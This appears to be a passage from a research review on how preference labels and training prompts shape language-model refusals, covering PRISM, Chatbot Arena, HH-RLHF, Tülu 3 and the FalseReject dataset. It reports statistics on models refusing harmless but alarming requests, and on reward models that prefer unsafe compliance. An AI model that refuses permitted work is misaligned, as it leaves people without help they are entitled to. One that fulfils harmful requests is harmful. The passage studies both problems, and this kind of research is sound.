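PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions for starting conversations about values but different kinds of responses to compare. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these differed mostly in content. As a result, PRISM contains strong preferences about refusals, while the main preferences in Community Alignment are about things such as lists, practical advice and sustainability.

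The next table shows how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8% | 4% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
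| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% | 22% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10% | 15% |

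HH-RLHF's raters favoured refusals of violent and illegal requests but disliked deflection in general. This fits Bai and colleagues' report that workers rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. So the same raters could make an assistant more or less evasive, depending on the share of harmful prompts in the data. PRISM's annotators disliked both silence and strong opinions, and seem to have wanted balanced answers.

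Tülu 3 is the exception because most of its labels come from GPT-4o, the judge that was fairly tolerant of refusals in Pasch's comparison. The rubric might explain the difference, since none of its four criteria rewards a refusal for preventing harm. But Tülu 3's prompts and responses also differ from Chatbot Arena's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rubric's effect.

Movva and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels in one experiment. They trained a 3B reward model on Chatbot Arena. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random choice would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. They then found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused an unsafe request while the other fulfilled it, and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them. With all 1,000 reversed, the safety score rose to 46.2%, and the scores for other abilities stayed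 about the same.

The prompts and responses were identical, so the labels alone caused the change. This helps explain why Tülu 2 became much less safe when Ivison and colleagues trained it on Chatbot Arena. But the experiment compares altered labels with original ones, so it doesn't show how model judges differ from people. A reward model that favoured every refusal could also do well on harmful requests, so the test should also include harmless requests that sound alarming.

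Reversing those labels also changes which assistants look best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's rankings this way, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning.

### Adding harmless prompts that sound alarming

The mix of prompts can make a model refuse too much even if the response writer never makes a mistake. Suppose an SFT dataset has 100 prompts about weapons, 90 harmful and 10 harmless, and the writer refuses only the harmful ones. A model that can't tell them apart fits the data best by refusing 90% of prompts about weapons. If the developer adds 80 harmless prompts about weapons with helpful answers, that rate falls to 50%. Real models can partly tell such prompts apart, and more harmless examples should also help them learn the difference.

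*FalseReject* supplies about 15,000 training prompts that sound unsafe but aren't. One model wrote candidates, and another tried to judge whether they were really harmful. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of a group of other models refused and that passed a final check for harmlessness. The responses follow a set format. They point out the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one in detail, explain any concerns about the other, and close with a reminder to be careful.

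Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned five base models on the mixture. The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B. The first two columns are for harmless prompts, and the last two are for harmful ones.

| Training data | Direct refusals, FalseReject test | Direct refusals, OR-Bench | Full compliance, Sorry-Bench | Full compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
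| Tülu 3 | 42.6% | 55.4% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 and FalseReject | 1.2% | 35.3% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 2.7% | 1.7% | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

With Tülu 3 as the general data, the new examples nearly eliminated direct refusals on FalseReject's own test without increasing compliance with harmful requests. The drop was half as large on OR-Bench, which other researchers built. FalseReject's training and test prompts come from the same process, so the first result probably overstates the benefit for other kinds of prompt. The other four models' refusal rates on FalseReject's harmless prompts also fell, from 30–35% to 1–4%.

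The added responses had a different format from Tülu 3's and probably a different writer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The OpenThoughts comparison comes closer because DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the general answers and the added ones. Only the model's instructions, the prompts and the number of examples changed.

The OpenThoughts results also show that the prompts can't be the whole explanation. All 1,300 added prompts were harmless, and none of the intended answers was a direct refusal, yet full compliance with Sorry-Bench's harmful requests fell from 67.1% to 2.2%. Harmless prompts with ordinary helpful answers would be very unlikely to have this effect. More likely, the responses taught the model to look for an unsafe reading of each request by discussing one themselves.

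The safety scores count both direct refusals and safe partial answers as safe, so a model could replace every refusal of a harmful request with a safe partial answer and keep the same score. The experiments also used only one ratio, about nine general examples to one from FalseReject. The results don't show how many alarming but harmless prompts a mixture needs, or how the effect would change if the mixture also contained more harmful or borderline prompts.

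### Crossing writers with prompts

The labels in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF mostly affect which requests an assistant declines, because they reward or penalise refusal itself. Constitutional AI mainly affects the wording of refusals, since it was meant to keep the assistant declining unethical requests but have it explain why. FalseReject changes both by adding prompts that call for an answer and a format for giving it.

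None of these studies crosses the response writer or the judge with the prompts. The table for Llama-3 8B covers two general datasets, each with and without FalseReject, and shows a strong interaction: adding FalseReject mainly reduced needless refusals with Tülu 3 and harmful compliance with OpenThoughts. This interaction can't be attributed to the prompts, the writers or the format alone, because the two general datasets differ in all three.

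A proper test could use one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless but alarming ones, with people and a model each answering both sets under the same guidelines. Researchers would then train four models, each on one combination of prompt set and answer source mixed into the same general data. They would need to measure refusal rates separately on harmful and harmless prompts. They should compare the wording of refusals only on requests that all four models decline, because a model that refuses more often also refuses more borderline requests, which may call for gentler language.
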